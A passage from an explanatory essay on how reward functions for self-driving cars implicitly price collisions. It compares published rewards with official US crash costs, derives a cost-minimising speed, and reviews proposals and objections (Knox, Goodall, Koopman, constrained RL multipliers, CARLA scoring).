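| Time on board | $21.10 per person-hour | −$0.0009 per step |
| Time spent waiting for pick-up | $38.80 per person-hour | −$0.0016 per step |
| Fuel and wear | $0.56 per mile | −$0.00035 per metre |
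| Damage-only crash | $9,500 | −$9,500 |
| Injury crash | $329,500 | −$329,500 |
| Fatal crash | $14.8 million | −$14.8 million |

A trip also needs a positive value, or the car would never leave. If the designer sets that value to the expected fare, the reward should deduct only the cost of delay beyond the expected travel time. Deducting the cost of all the travel time would count the expected time twice, because the fare already accounts for it.

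Each car in a collision should have the full cost of the crash subtracted from its reward, because either driver could have prevented the crash. USDOT assumes 1.77 vehicles per damage-only crash, so adding up the penalties for all cars would overstate the total harm.

Simulators record impact speed but usually not injuries, so a designer would also need an estimate of how likely each grade of injury is at each speed for each kind of victim. The official tables don't include these probabilities. They also assign an injury the same cost whoever suffers it, so a higher penalty for hitting pedestrians, like the one Li and Okhrin chose, would have to come from pedestrians' greater chance of being badly hurt.

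Official prices can also change for political reasons. USDOT's 2024 guidance valued a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted that year at $241, but the department dropped that value altogether in May 2025. A reward that took its fuel weight from federal guidance would have changed too.

In Toromanoff's reward, a crash forfeits ten seconds of driving. That would hardly matter at these prices, since ten seconds at 50 km/h earns only 28 cents with a fare of $2 per kilometre. But crash weights this large bring back the training problem described earlier. If the running example's 10 points per kilometre stand for the $2 fare, a point is worth 20 cents and a $179,000 crash carries a penalty of 895,000 points.

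### Published rewards in dollars

Two published rewards rank crashing below staying parked. The table converts their delays per collision, calculated earlier, into costs using the same value of time.

| Reward | Delay equal to one collision | Dollars per collision |
|---|---|---|
| Left turn, any speed | 200 seconds | $1.78 |
| LeTS-Drive, standstill | 8 minutes | $4.45 |
| LeTS-Drive, 1.35 m/s | 39 minutes | $21 |
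| LeTS-Drive, 10 m/s | 28 hours | $895 |

The left-turn reward thus implies that a crash costs less than a bus ticket, while the average police-reported crash costs about 100,000 times as much. On the same scale, the +1 for completing the turn is worth 18 cents.

LeTS-Drive's collisions mostly happen at walking pace, so comparing them with the average crash would be unfair. If one of these collisions counts as a possible injury, at $118,000, the reward's penalty is too low by a factor of about 5,700. At 10 metres per second, a serious injury is plausible, and the factor is about 1,400. Making the penalty grow with the square of the speed therefore reduces the shortfall, but the penalty is still too low at every speed.

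Converting the break-even distances at the $2 fare gives even smaller sums: 22 cents for the left turn (0.11 kilometres) and about $2 for LeTS-Drive (1.02 kilometres). None of these designers had dollars in mind, so the sums show only how much avoiding hitting someone would be worth if the weights were taken literally.

### Choosing a speed

Speed is where a car on a fixed route trades time against crashes most directly. If v is the speed and λ(v) the number of crashes per kilometre at that speed, the cost of a kilometre is

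nT/v + λ(v) × K(v)

Driving faster lowers the first term and raises the second. K depends on v as well, because faster crashes do more harm.

The power model is a common way to describe the second term. Nilsson (2004), in *Traffic Safety Dimensions and the Power Model to Describe the Effect of Speed on Safety*, estimated from changes in Swedish speed limits that fatal crashes rise with the fourth power of average traffic speed and injury crashes with the square. A 10 per cent rise in average speed therefore means about 46 per cent more fatal crashes and 21 per cent more injury crashes.

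Suppose that traffic on a highway averages 100 km/h and has crashes at the national rate of 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles. With the severity mix above, fatal crashes cost 9.4 cents a kilometre and all other crashes 11.7 cents. If damage-only crashes also rise with the square of the speed, the cost in dollars per kilometre is

32.07/v + 0.094 × (v/100)⁴ + 0.117 × (v/100)²

| Speed | Time | Crashes | Total per km |
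|---|---|---|---|
| 70 km/h | 45.8¢ | 8.0¢ | 53.8¢ |
| 80 km/h | 40.1¢ | 11.3¢ | 51.4¢ |
| 86 km/h | 37.3¢ | 13.8¢ | 51.1¢ |
| 100 km/h | 32.1¢ | 21.1¢ | 53.2¢ |
| 110 km/h | 29.2¢ | 28.0¢ | 57.1¢ |
| 120 km/h | 26.7¢ | 36.4¢ | 63.1¢ |

The best speed is about 86 km/h, or 53 miles per hour. Any speed from 80 to 90 km/h costs within half a cent of the minimum, but the cost climbs quickly above 100 km/h.

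Crash costs rise so steeply with speed that even large changes in the price of crashes move the best speed only moderately. Doubling every crash cost lowers it from 86 to 72 km/h, and halving every crash cost raises it to 101 km/h. Halving the crash rate has the same effect as halving the costs, so the best speed would also be 101 km/h on a motorway with half the national crash rate. NHTSA's total of 42 cents a mile is about 50 cents at 2023 prices, compared with 34 cents in this calculation, which leaves out unreported crashes. Using 50 cents lowers the best speed to 78 km/h.

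The calculation leaves out fuel, and including it would lower the best speed a little further. The result also applies to a change in the speed of all traffic, because that is what Nilsson measured. One car driving at 86 among others driving at 110 may be no safer than if it matched their speed, so the result is more useful for setting a speed limit than for choosing the speed of a single robotaxi.

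The formula's best speed rises with the number of passengers, from 77 km/h with one person on board to 108 km/h with four. Some increase makes sense because a delay wastes four people's time. But a crash would also hurt four people, and the formula uses the cost of an average crash however many are on board. An empty robotaxi has n = 0, so its time is worth nothing and the best speed is the lowest possible. A designer would have to add the cost of the vehicle's own time and of delaying the drivers behind it.

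### Values implied by speed limits

If someone chooses a speed knowing the risk, we can also run the calculation backwards to find the VSL their choice implies. On the highway above, 100 km/h is the best speed only if the VSL is about $6.8 million, and 110 km/h only if it is about $4.4 million.

*Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life* (Ashenfelter and Greenstone, 2004) estimates the tradeoff between travel time and deaths from real decisions. In 1987 the US federal government let states raise the speed limit on rural interstate highways from 55 to 65 miles per hour, and the paper compares states that did with states that didn't. Speeds rose by about 4 per cent (2.5 miles per hour) and death rates by roughly 35 per cent. In the 21 adopting states with complete data, drivers saved about 125,000 hours for each additional death.

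At the average hourly wage, those hours were worth $1.54 million in 1997 dollars, or very roughly $2.6 million at 2023 prices. This is an upper bound on the VSL of any state that knowingly accepted the trade, with a sampling error of about a third. At USDOT's prices, the trade would require five times as many hours, 626,000 per death.

The weak point of this estimate is the 35 per cent rise in fatal crashes. Under Nilsson's fourth power, a 4 per cent rise in speed should bring only about 17 per cent more. If that were right, the states would have saved twice as many hours per death and the bound would double, though it would still be well under half of USDOT's value. It is also far from certain that legislators knew how many deaths to expect. If a state underestimated them, it accepted a trade it didn't intend, and we could infer little from its decision about how it values life.

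In *What is the optimal speed limit on freeways?*, Van Benthem (2015) studied speed limit increases in western states in 1987 and 1996 and separated drivers' gains from everyone else's losses. Raising the limit by 10 miles per hour increased actual speeds by 3 to 4 miles per hour, crashes by 9 to 15 per cent and fatal crashes by 34 to 60 per cent, and it worsened air pollution near the roads. The social costs were three to ten times the social benefits. For an individual driver, going faster was worthwhile at any value of a statistical life (VSL) up to $6 million, but a government counting all the harm would need a VSL below $0.9 million to justify the higher limit.

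Because of that gap, a carmaker that learns its weights from how people drive, or sets them to please its passengers, would copy the private trade-off and leave out most of the harm to others. Applying the official prices to every victim would make the car drive more slowly than its passengers would choose.

The estimates from these studies differ from the wage evidence by a factor of two to fifteen, depending on whose choices are used. Official values may be too high for driving, or drivers and legislators may underrate the danger, which would make their choices a poor source of weights. Van Benthem's results support the second explanation for speed limits, because a VSL under $0.9 million would be hard to reconcile with almost any of the government's other safety spending.

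### Low and high official values

In *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* (2013), USDOT told analysts to repeat their calculations with VSLs of $5.2 million and $12.9 million, below and above the central value of $9.1 million. Scaled to 2023, the low and high values are about $7.5 million and $18.7 million. Under USDOT's ranges for travel time, an average hour is worth between about $15.10 and $25.30. In the table, the cost of deaths and injuries scales with the VSL, while the cost of damage-only crashes stays fixed.

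| Prices | Average crash | Delay worth one average crash | Delay worth one serious injury | Best speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low VSL, high value of time | $105,000 | 2,700 hours | 18,600 hours | 102 km/h |
| Low VSL | $105,000 | 3,300 hours | 22,400 hours | 98 km/h |
| Central values | $179,000 | 5,600 hours | 39,100 hours | 86 km/h |
| High VSL | $251,000 | 7,800 hours | 55,500 hours | 79 km/h |
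| High VSL, low value of time | $251,000 | 10,900 hours | 77,300 hours | 72 km/h |
| Australian VSL, US value of time | $53,000 | 1,650 hours | 10,500 hours | 115 km/h |

Across the official American range, the number of travel hours equivalent to one crash varies by a factor of four, and the best speed varies from 72 to 102 km/h. Passengers would feel a large difference between those speeds, so designers have to choose which price to use and can't settle the question by citing an official value. The Australian row mixes prices from two countries, and a lower Australian value of time would bring the best speed back down.

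The estimates in the table differ far less from each other than from the published rewards. Even the lowest estimate is 1,650 hours of travel time for an average crash, about 30,000 times the 200 seconds in the left-turn reward.

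## Proposals to state driving rewards in money, and the objections

Few people have proposed basing driving software on prices like these, and very few have built anything that uses them.

### Net profit for everyone a drive affects

Knox and colleagues suggest a reward equal to the change in expected net profit that a drive causes, summed over all stakeholders. These include passengers, nearby pedestrians and cyclists, manufacturers, taxi companies and society at large. Every term would be in dollars, so the designer could add them without choosing weights.

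Researchers already use money as the reward when they train programs for stock trading and tax collection. For driving, Knox and colleagues would price non-financial outcomes by what people are willing to pay for them, which they found surprisingly straightforward in some cases, such as the value of a statistical life (VSL). They don't give a formula or train a car with such a reward.

Their article also describes unsolved problems. Breaking the law can lead to fines, hours in court or prison, and there is no obvious way to convert these into one another. Late braking can frighten a passenger even when it is safe, and passenger surveys are a biased measure of that fear. Knox and colleagues also found no method to measure how well a reward matches stakeholders' interests, so it would be hard to show that a dollar reward is better than a hand-tuned one.

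Adding up net profit also has an ethical consequence. If a risky manoeuvre gains the car's owner $2 and exposes a pedestrian to $1 of expected harm, the total rises even if no one compensates the pedestrian.

### A table of risks in a Google patent

Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, objects to discussing the ethics of self-driving cars mainly through dilemmas in which a car must choose whom to kill. Most driving decisions, such as how much room to leave a pedestrian, involve small, uncertain risks. Goodall would treat these decisions as risk management, multiplying the magnitude of each bad outcome by its probability and adding up the results for each option.

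His example comes from a patent by Eric Teller and Peter Lombrozo that Google received in 2015. A car is waiting behind a large truck that hides the traffic light. Moving into the left lane would show whether the light is red or the truck has broken down, but the move has risks.

| Bad event | Magnitude | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large truck hits the car | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
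| Oncoming vehicle hits the car | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| Vehicle in the left lane hits the car from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| Car hits a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| Car loses the current camera view | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Car loses information from another sensor | 2 | 25% | 0.5 |
| Move interferes with a planned right turn | 50 | 100% if planned, otherwise 0% | 50 or 0 |

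The penalties add up to 8 points, or 58 if the car plans to turn right. Moving is worthwhile if the better view is worth more than that.

The magnitudes are not in units of money, and Goodall says they are only examples. They still imply an exchange rate, in which hitting a pedestrian is as bad as spoiling 2,000 right turns. If a spoiled turn means a two-minute detour, 2,000 of them add up to 67 hours of delay. At official American prices, a serious injury is equivalent to 39,000 hours of delay. The probabilities are also unrealistic, since together they imply a collision in about one of every 2,000 such moves.

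Goodall refers readers to USDOT for actual dollar values, which were then $9.4 million per death prevented and $13.30 per person-hour. For injuries, Goodall points to an earlier edition of the federal crash-cost study.

He argues that this method is easier to inspect than machine learning. After a crash, investigators could look up the magnitudes and probabilities behind the car's decision, and engineers could adjust them. If a car learned from a dollar reward instead, anyone could read its prices, but its estimates of risk would be hard to extract from its neural network.

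### Weighing crash losses against the cost of sensors

Di, Chen and Talley (2020), in *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles*, model how the law affects the amount of safety a manufacturer buys. A lawmaker sets standards of care for human drivers and autonomous cars, a single manufacturer chooses how good its sensors should be, and human drivers then decide how carefully to drive. The manufacturer minimises

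w₁ × p × S + w₂ × p² × L₁ + w₃ × 2p(1 − p) × s × L₂

Here p is the share of cars that are autonomous and S is the sensor cost. L₁ is the expected loss when two autonomous cars meet, L₂ is the expected loss when one meets a human driver, and s is the manufacturer's share of L₂. The three weights add up to 1.

The share s depends on how much care each side took relative to its standard. If the standards are equal and the autonomous car takes twice as much care as the human, the manufacturer pays a third of the loss. If the lawmaker then doubles the standard for autonomous cars, the manufacturer pays half. The lawmaker aims to minimise the total cost to society, which is crash losses plus spending on care.

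In Di and colleagues' model, the manufacturer buys a level of care once, before its cars go on the road, so the model doesn't price individual driving decisions. It also uses weights. If the manufacturer simply counted dollars, w₁, w₂ and w₃ would be equal, but Di and colleagues leave them as free parameters and describe the ratios between such weights as rates of substitution between precaution and crash loss. They also find that human drivers may take less care when they think the roads have become safer, which a reward based on present crash rates would not account for.

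### Software that counts in euros or dollars

Driving software with rewards stated in money is hard to find. The clearest example is in *Tactical Decision Making for Autonomous Trucks by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani, 2024), in which researchers from Chalmers University of Technology and Volvo rewarded a simulated truck in euros for driving 2.2 kilometres along a motorway among 15 cars.

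| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Reaching the target | +€2.78 |
| Driver | −€50 an hour |
| Electricity | −€0.50 per kWh |
| Collision, near collision or leaving the road | −€1,000 each |

The €2.78 is the cost of an ideal trip plus 20 per cent profit. By the method used earlier for published rewards, driving breaks even with staying parked at about 300 kilometres per collision, if the parked truck is charged driver pay until the 500-second time limit. That is far stricter than any reward examined so far, but it still allows hundreds of times as many collisions per kilometre as human drivers have.

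The truck learned badly from these prices, which also included a charge of 0.1 for each lane change. It drove at only 2.4 metres per second and reached the target on 3.6 per cent of test drives. Pathare and colleagues attribute this to the profit on a successful trip, which was only 46 cents. When they multiplied the arrival payment by 36, the truck reached the target on 98.8 per cent of drives and crashed or left the road on 0.8 per cent. With the multiplier, a collision cost the revenue of 10 trips instead of 360, and the break-even distance fell from about 300 kilometres to 22.

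The true prices can still be used to score both trucks. Without discounting, and leaving out near misses and lane changes, the truck that learned with the multiplier averages about −€9 a drive. The crawling truck averages about −€37, because it still crashed or left the road on 3 per cent of drives. The better driver scores higher at the true prices, so the crawling was a failure of training rather than of the prices. A parked truck scores −€7, which is better than either, so by these prices neither truck was safe enough to send out.

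Dividing the driver and energy costs by the distance covered in each step raised the success rate to about 73 per cent without the multiplier. However, the resulting reward is no longer a sum of money, because it adds euros per metre to euros.

In the follow-up *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles*, Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani (2026) keep safety, driver cost and energy cost as three separate euro amounts, partly because a single total may hide the trade-offs. They train one network that takes a weight for each amount as an input, so an operator can change the balance after training. In an empty simulation, the truck's speeds and costs closely matched the calculated optimum of 24 metres per second and €3.68 in driver pay and electricity over 3 kilometres.

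Stating the reward in euros was meant to settle how to trade safety against other costs, but Pathare and colleagues then weight the euros, which makes that trade-off a matter of choice again. The total is a true cost only if all three weights are equal. With a weight of 0.8 on driver cost and 0.1 on safety, one euro of the driver's pay counts as much as eight euros of crash damage. They present only policies that had no collisions, but they tested each one on only five drives, and a truck that crashed on one drive in ten would complete all five without a crash 59 per cent of the time.

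*Don't Get Yourself into Trouble! Risk-aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) describes a planner that chooses among routes and times of day by the risk of hitting pedestrians. The planner doesn't learn from a reward, but it values a death at $10 million, a figure based on recommended insurance cover for company vehicles. The paper argues that the exact sum doesn't affect the choice as long as it is the same for every option. That is true when deaths are the only loss. If delay also has a dollar value, a planner that values a life at $1 million will accept ten times as much risk to save an hour as one that values it at $10 million.

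*Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (2022) uses a common "utility cost" for collisions, but bases it on severity levels from 1 to 5 instead of sums of money.

### A price for small risks is not a licence to kill

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is a price for small risks of death. Goodall points out that paying the VSL of $9.4 million doesn't make it legal to kill someone, and that rescuers don't consult the figure when miners are trapped underground. The VSL helps set priorities among safety measures before anyone knows who would die.

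Most driving decisions concern small risks. At official prices, arriving ten seconds sooner is worth about 9 cents for a car with average occupancy. That justifies adding at most a 1-in-166-million chance of a fatal crash, or a 1-in-1.3-million chance of a collision priced as a possible injury. The LeTS-Drive reward accepts a 1-in-230 chance of hitting a pedestrian at walking pace for the same ten seconds. A car would have to save about 460,000 hours to offset one fatal crash at official prices.

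The reply doesn't cover a crash that the car can no longer avoid, where it may have to choose between two people who are both likely to die. For risks that approach certainty, Goodall suggests letting the value of a life rise steeply with the probability of death. This would be awkward in a reward calculated every tenth of a second. A manoeuvre with a 1 per cent chance of killing someone can be spread over 20 steps with a chance of about 1 in 2,000 each, and each step alone would get the low value, so the designer would have to estimate the risk of whole manoeuvres.

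Another objection is that pedestrians have not consented to the risk. A worker who takes a dangerous job gets higher pay for it, but a pedestrian gets nothing when a robotaxi passes too close. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, cite research suggesting that people might tolerate automated cars four to five times as safe as human drivers, but would broadly accept them only if they were a hundred times as safe. This research concerns crash rates, not prices, but it suggests that the price people put on their own risks is too low for risks that a machine imposes on them. A designer could multiply the official figure to allow for this, but the sources here don't include a multiplier.

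### Richer passengers and poorer countries

The value of a statistical life (VSL) tends to rise with income, and official figures differ widely between countries. A reward based on local figures would therefore make a car accept more crash risk in poorer places. Governments avoid this problem within a country by using one value for everyone, and designers can do the same. Across countries, designers have to choose between local figures and a single world figure, which treats all lives alike but may make cars slower than people in a poorer country would want. Knox and colleagues expect values to differ between regions, and suggest either separate rewards or a single reward that takes the region into account.

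The value of travel time raises the same problem inside one city. If a company used each passenger's own value of time, doubling that value would raise the best speed from 86 to 101 km/h in the earlier highway calculation. If all traffic sped up that much, fatal crashes per kilometre would rise by about 90 per cent under Nilsson's fourth-power rule, and many of the victims would be people who gained nothing from the saved time.

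Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, takes this further. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he asks how many fire trucks a car may block if a rich passenger in a hurry will pay the traffic tickets. Using one average value of time for all passengers removes the advantage of being rich, but the car could still break a law whenever the benefit exceeded the fine. A designer who wants the car to obey a law even then has to make that a rule separate from the reward.

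### Averages and the people behind them

Koopman mainly objects to relying on any single total. Suppose all American cars became autonomous and road deaths fell from 40,000 to 10,000 a year, but every victim was a child in a school crosswalk, hit by a speeding car that had run a red light. He doubts the public would celebrate the 30,000 saved lives. In a less extreme case, robotaxi passengers never die but pedestrian deaths triple. Tripling the 7,522 pedestrian deaths in 2022 gives about 22,600 deaths a year, so the total would still fall by more than two-fifths.

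Goodall gives examples in which harm shifts without anyone intending it:

- A 2014 patent by Dmitri Dolgov and Christopher Urmson describes a car that, with a truck on its left and a small car on its right, moves towards the small car because hitting it would do less harm. Over millions of miles, truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes and the drivers of small cars slightly more.
- A car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, and that minimises injury, will always choose the one wearing a helmet.
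- A car that leaves more room behind heavy vehicles may end up hitting more small, cheap cars, which people on low incomes may be more likely to own.

Money could make the last of these worse. If the reward prices repairs at what they cost, hitting a cheap car is a bargain.

One reply is to calculate each road user's risk separately. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) describes a planner that does this for each path the car could take. The planner combines the probability of a collision with a harm score between 0 and 1, which depends on the change in speed and the area of impact. A designer could convert these risks to dollars and still see who bears them, but would then have to decide which distributions of risk are acceptable.

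Another reply is to give some victims a higher weight. Koopman and Widen quote Goodall's example of an automated car that kills 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians. With equal weights, the car saves a net 900 lives. If a pedestrian's death counts more than ten times as much as an occupant's, the car does net harm. Koopman asks whether the weight should be two or three, and what it should be for a child, and concludes that "a single weighted metric is the wrong approach entirely". He would set a minimum standard for each concern and require the car to meet all of them, which is closer to a limit on crashes than to a price on them.

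The disagreement is about whether any benefit to passengers could make up for a given increase in pedestrian deaths. Someone who thinks it could, at some ratio, can write that ratio into a dollar reward, but no finite price on a death can represent the view that no benefit is enough.

### Whose costs the reward counts

Pathare and colleagues charge €1,000 for a collision, which is the truck owner's share of an insurance claim. The US truck regulator puts the cost of even a damage-only truck crash at roughly 45 times that amount. Their reward is realistic as a company's budget, but it leaves out most of the cost of a crash, which the insurer and the victims bear.

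Liability law can narrow the gap between a company's costs and society's. In the model by Di and colleagues, a manufacturer that bears a third of the loss would count a $179,000 crash with a human driver as about $60,000. When two of its own cars collide, it pays the full cost. But when autonomous cars have a 10 per cent market share, only 1 per cent of encounters are between two of them, while 18 per cent are between an autonomous car and a human driver. Di and colleagues also describe a 2019 proposal by Steven Shavell that amounts to a tax on accidents once all cars are autonomous. Such a tax would make a company's costs match society's, so the same reward could serve both. Until then, a designer who wants the reward to reflect the full cost has to include it, as Knox and colleagues intend to do by summing over all stakeholders.

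A crash can also cost a company more than the value of the harm it causes. Koopman argues in *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles* that the public judges each crash by asking whether a human driver would have avoided it. He describes a Cruise robotaxi that hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, stopped, and then dragged the person down the street while pulling over. At official prices, that might count as one serious injury, valued at $1.25 million. Di and colleagues suggest that for a new technology, lost public trust does a manufacturer more damage than the crash itself, and in one version of their model, the manufacturer's market share falls as crash losses rise. A reward based on company profit would therefore reward the car more for avoiding embarrassing crashes than for avoiding equally harmful ordinary ones.

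### Double counting and half-finished trips

A comprehensive crash cost already includes repairs, so a designer who adds a separate repair term counts them twice. Knox and colleagues give a similar example of a term for breaking the law that includes costs to other people already covered by the collision term. The truck reward subtracts €1,000 for a near miss and €1,000 for a collision, so a truck that comes too close and then hits something may lose €2,000.

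Taking all crash costs from one official table prevents most of these bookkeeping errors. The errors can also be small. Counting damage-only crashes twice, for example, would add only about 4 per cent to the average crash cost. Knox and colleagues treat redundant reward terms as a warning sign and missing ones as a definite flaw.

Pricing progress is harder because half a trip is rarely worth half as much as a whole one. Knox and colleagues suspect that the worst place to get out is far from both the start and the destination. The loss from not arriving also depends on the purpose of the trip. Someone on the way to a pharmacy may need urgent medicine or just want a snack, and the car won't have that information. They suggest making a rough estimate from whatever information is available and letting passengers say when arriving is especially important.

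Rewarding only arrival, as the truck reward does, avoids giving every metre the same value, but it left the truck with little to learn from until it reached the target. A passenger's urgency should change only the value of saved time, because a late passenger gains more from each saved minute but injuring a pedestrian costs no less.

### The price already in the weights

The strongest argument for stating a price for a crash is that every driving reward already implies one. The left-turn reward implies $1.78 per collision, a figure nobody chose. Leaving dollar amounts out of the reward keeps the trade-off but makes it harder to criticise. Goodall makes a related point that in ordinary driving, a car's lane position, its following distance and the room it leaves a pedestrian all carry some risk, and once engineers put these choices into software, any imbalance in that risk leads to real crashes.

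This argument doesn't show that the official prices are right, or that a single total is the best way to use them. A figure from a government table can also look more certain than it is. And the price in the reward is only one influence on a trained car's behaviour, as shown by the truck that crashed more often under the stricter prices.

Still, a reward stated in money is easier to criticize. Critics of the truck reward can object that €1,000 is an insurance payment and not the cost of a crash, and can propose a better figure. If a paper sets the penalty at −10, they first have to work out how much progress would offset it. The factor of 36 has to be public for the same reason, since the truck that drove well was trained with it.

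## Alternatives to a fixed price per collision

Instead of choosing a collision penalty, designers can limit the crash rate, rank safety above progress, or multiply progress by a factor for each crash. Each design still implies an exchange rate between progress and collisions, though the designer never states it.

### Limits on the crash rate

With a crash limit, the designer asks for the most progress that a car can make without exceeding a maximum number of collisions:

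maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

J_R is the expected distance under policy π, J_C is the expected number of collisions, and d is the limit. The usual method turns the limit into a penalty that adjusts itself during training. It uses the Lagrangian

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

where λ, the multiplier, is zero or more. For any given λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so the policy with the highest L is also the one with the highest J_R − λJ_C. That is the two-term reward again, with 1 point per kilometre and a collision penalty of λ. The multiplier is therefore an exchange rate in kilometres per collision. The algorithm raises it while the car crashes too often and lowers it, at most to zero, while the car crashes less than the limit allows:

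λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C − d))

Here α is a small step size. If λ settles at λ*, relaxing the limit by a small amount δ lets the car cover λ*δ more kilometres. Economists call such a number a shadow price, the progress given up for each unit the limit tightens.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, has an exercise with two policies whose returns are 90 and 70 and whose costs are 12 and 5, under a cost limit of 8. Suppose the returns are the thousands of kilometres a robotaxi covers in a year, and the costs are its collisions. Only the second, more careful policy meets the limit by itself, but the taxi can cover more distance within the limit by mixing the two. If it uses the fast policy on three days out of seven and the careful one on the rest, it has 8 collisions and covers 78,600 kilometres. The table adds the option of staying parked.

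| Collision limit per year | Best plan | Distance | Shadow price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Always fast | 90,000 km | 0 |
| 8 | Fast 3 days in 7, otherwise careful | 78,600 km | 2,857 km per collision |
| 4 | Careful 4 days in 5, otherwise parked | 56,000 km | 14,000 km per collision |
| 0 | Always parked | 0 km | at least 14,000 km per collision |

The shadow price depends on the limit and on what the available policies can do. At a limit of 8, it is 2,857 kilometres per collision, because the fast policy drives 20,000 more kilometres and has 7 more collisions. Under a limit of one collision per 10,000 kilometres, the taxi can drive fast on two days out of five, and the trade between the two policies is still 2,857 kilometres per collision. So a designer who takes the limit from human crash rates doesn't set the exchange rate at the human distance between crashes.

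The textbook also discusses why a large collision penalty is not the same as a safety constraint. In the taxi example, which permits 8 collisions, a fixed penalty below 2,857 kilometres selects the fast policy, which breaks the limit, and a higher one selects the careful policy, which has only 5 collisions. No fixed penalty reliably produces a mixture of the two. However, a fixed penalty always gives the car some reason to avoid a crash, while a limit of 15 collisions gives it none. Under that limit, the fast policy, with 12 collisions, would be chosen over one that covered 89,900 kilometres with 6.

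In *CRLLK*, Gao, Singh and colleagues (2025) used a crash limit to train a small robot car to keep its lane in Duckietown, a platform for miniature self-driving cars. The car had to cover as much distance as it could with at most 0.02 collisions per drive. They compared this car with cars trained on a fixed reward.

| Training | Collisions per drive | Distance score |
|---|---|---|
| Limit, discrete actions | 0.17 | 69.0 |
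| Fixed reward, discrete actions | 0.38 | 46.6 |
| Limit, continuous actions | 0.05 | 62.4 |
| Fixed reward, continuous actions | 0.34 | 51.3 |

The cars with a limit drove farther and crashed less, but they still exceeded the limit by factors of 8.5 and 2.5. Gao and colleagues don't give the value of the collision multiplier, so readers can't calculate their cars' final exchange rate. Their printed update rule has a minus sign where the rule above has a plus, which would lower the multiplier whenever the car crashed too often. Given the results, this is probably a misprint.

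*Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports multipliers for a simulated robot that moves among coloured zones. Two versions of its method ended with multipliers of 0.0048 and 0.0018. A standard method ended at 0, which suggests that its limit was no longer restricting the robot. Each multiplier is the reward deducted per unit of cost, and the cost is a weighted sum of rule violations, so a designer who uses this method for driving still has to decide how bad a collision is compared with running a red light.

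Li and Okhrin trained a car with collision penalties and a limit on the risk to all road users, then tested it on 75 recorded scenes not used in training. At limits of 1.0, 0.75 and 0.6, the average risk to others was 0.099, 0.088 and 0.071, compared with 0.398 for a car without the limit. The variation across scenes is large compared with the differences between the three limits, but not compared with the gap between those results and 0.398. Using the same risk measure as a fixed penalty in the reward gave an average of 0.158, though a heavier penalty might have done better.

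Learning the multiplier has its own difficulties. *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that the multiplier grew so fast after safety violations that it destabilised training. Raising its starting value from 4 to 6 made one standard method follow its path less accurately without making it much safer. The starting value shouldn't matter in theory, but in practice it is one more weight to tune. The algorithm also needs an estimate of how often the car crashes, which takes millions of kilometres of driving to obtain at human crash rates.

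Under a limit of zero collisions, the multiplier can never fall, because every collision raises it and the number of collisions can't drop below zero. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets this limit for groups of agents and caps the multiplier. If collisions continue, the multiplier reaches the cap and stays there, acting as a fixed penalty.

A limit on the total also ignores where the collisions happen, so the taxi could have all 8 of its collisions outside one school. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a program can keep its total under the limit and still break the safety rule at particular moments. Some methods therefore learn a separate multiplier for each situation, so the exchange rate varies between situations. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)*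 (2025) does this for a driving planner, and treats the multiplier as infinite once it passes a threshold that the designer has to set in advance.

### Safety first, progress as a tie-breaker

Under a strict priority ordering, the designer compares two policies by their collision risk and looks at progress only if the risks are equal. A policy that reduces the chance of a collision by one in a billion is preferred even if it makes every trip a day longer. No finite collision penalty in a weighted sum can reproduce this ordering. The ordering also violates the continuity axiom, because there is no crash probability at which setting off and staying parked are equally good.

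Strict use of this rule would forbid driving. Abouelazm and colleagues observe that the risk rises as soon as a car starts moving, which it must do to reach its destination. In the taxi example, the rule would choose parking, with 0 collisions, over the careful policy, which drives 70,000 kilometres. Even among cars that are already moving, two estimated risks are almost never exactly equal, so small errors in the estimates would decide most choices and progress would hardly ever matter.

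The same thing happens when designers rank the people at risk. Li and Okhrin describe an earlier planner that orders road users by priority and reduces their collision risks in that order. If the planner applied the order strictly, even the smallest reduction in risk to a pedestrian at the top would justify any increase in risk to someone lower down.

A threshold makes the ordering usable by letting the designer treat all policies below a certain collision rate as equally safe and pick the one that makes the most progress. For the taxi, a threshold of 8 collisions a year is the same as a crash limit of 8, so it gives the same mixture and the same 2,857 kilometres per collision.

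If the threshold applies to each decision instead of the whole year, risk below it carries no penalty, and risk above it is unacceptable however much progress it would allow. Small risks can then add up. A car allowed to ignore any risk below one in a million per second could drive at 50 km/h with a risk just under that limit all the time. It would crash about every 13,900 kilometres, nearly six times as often as human drivers do by the sensor-based count.

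### Multiplying progress by a factor for each crash

In the CARLA leaderboard, a public competition for driving software, the driving score for a route is the percentage completed times a penalty that starts at 1 and shrinks with each infraction, according to CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*. Hitting a pedestrian multiplies the penalty by 0.50, hitting another vehicle by 0.60 and hitting a static object by 0.65. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* lists the same factors.

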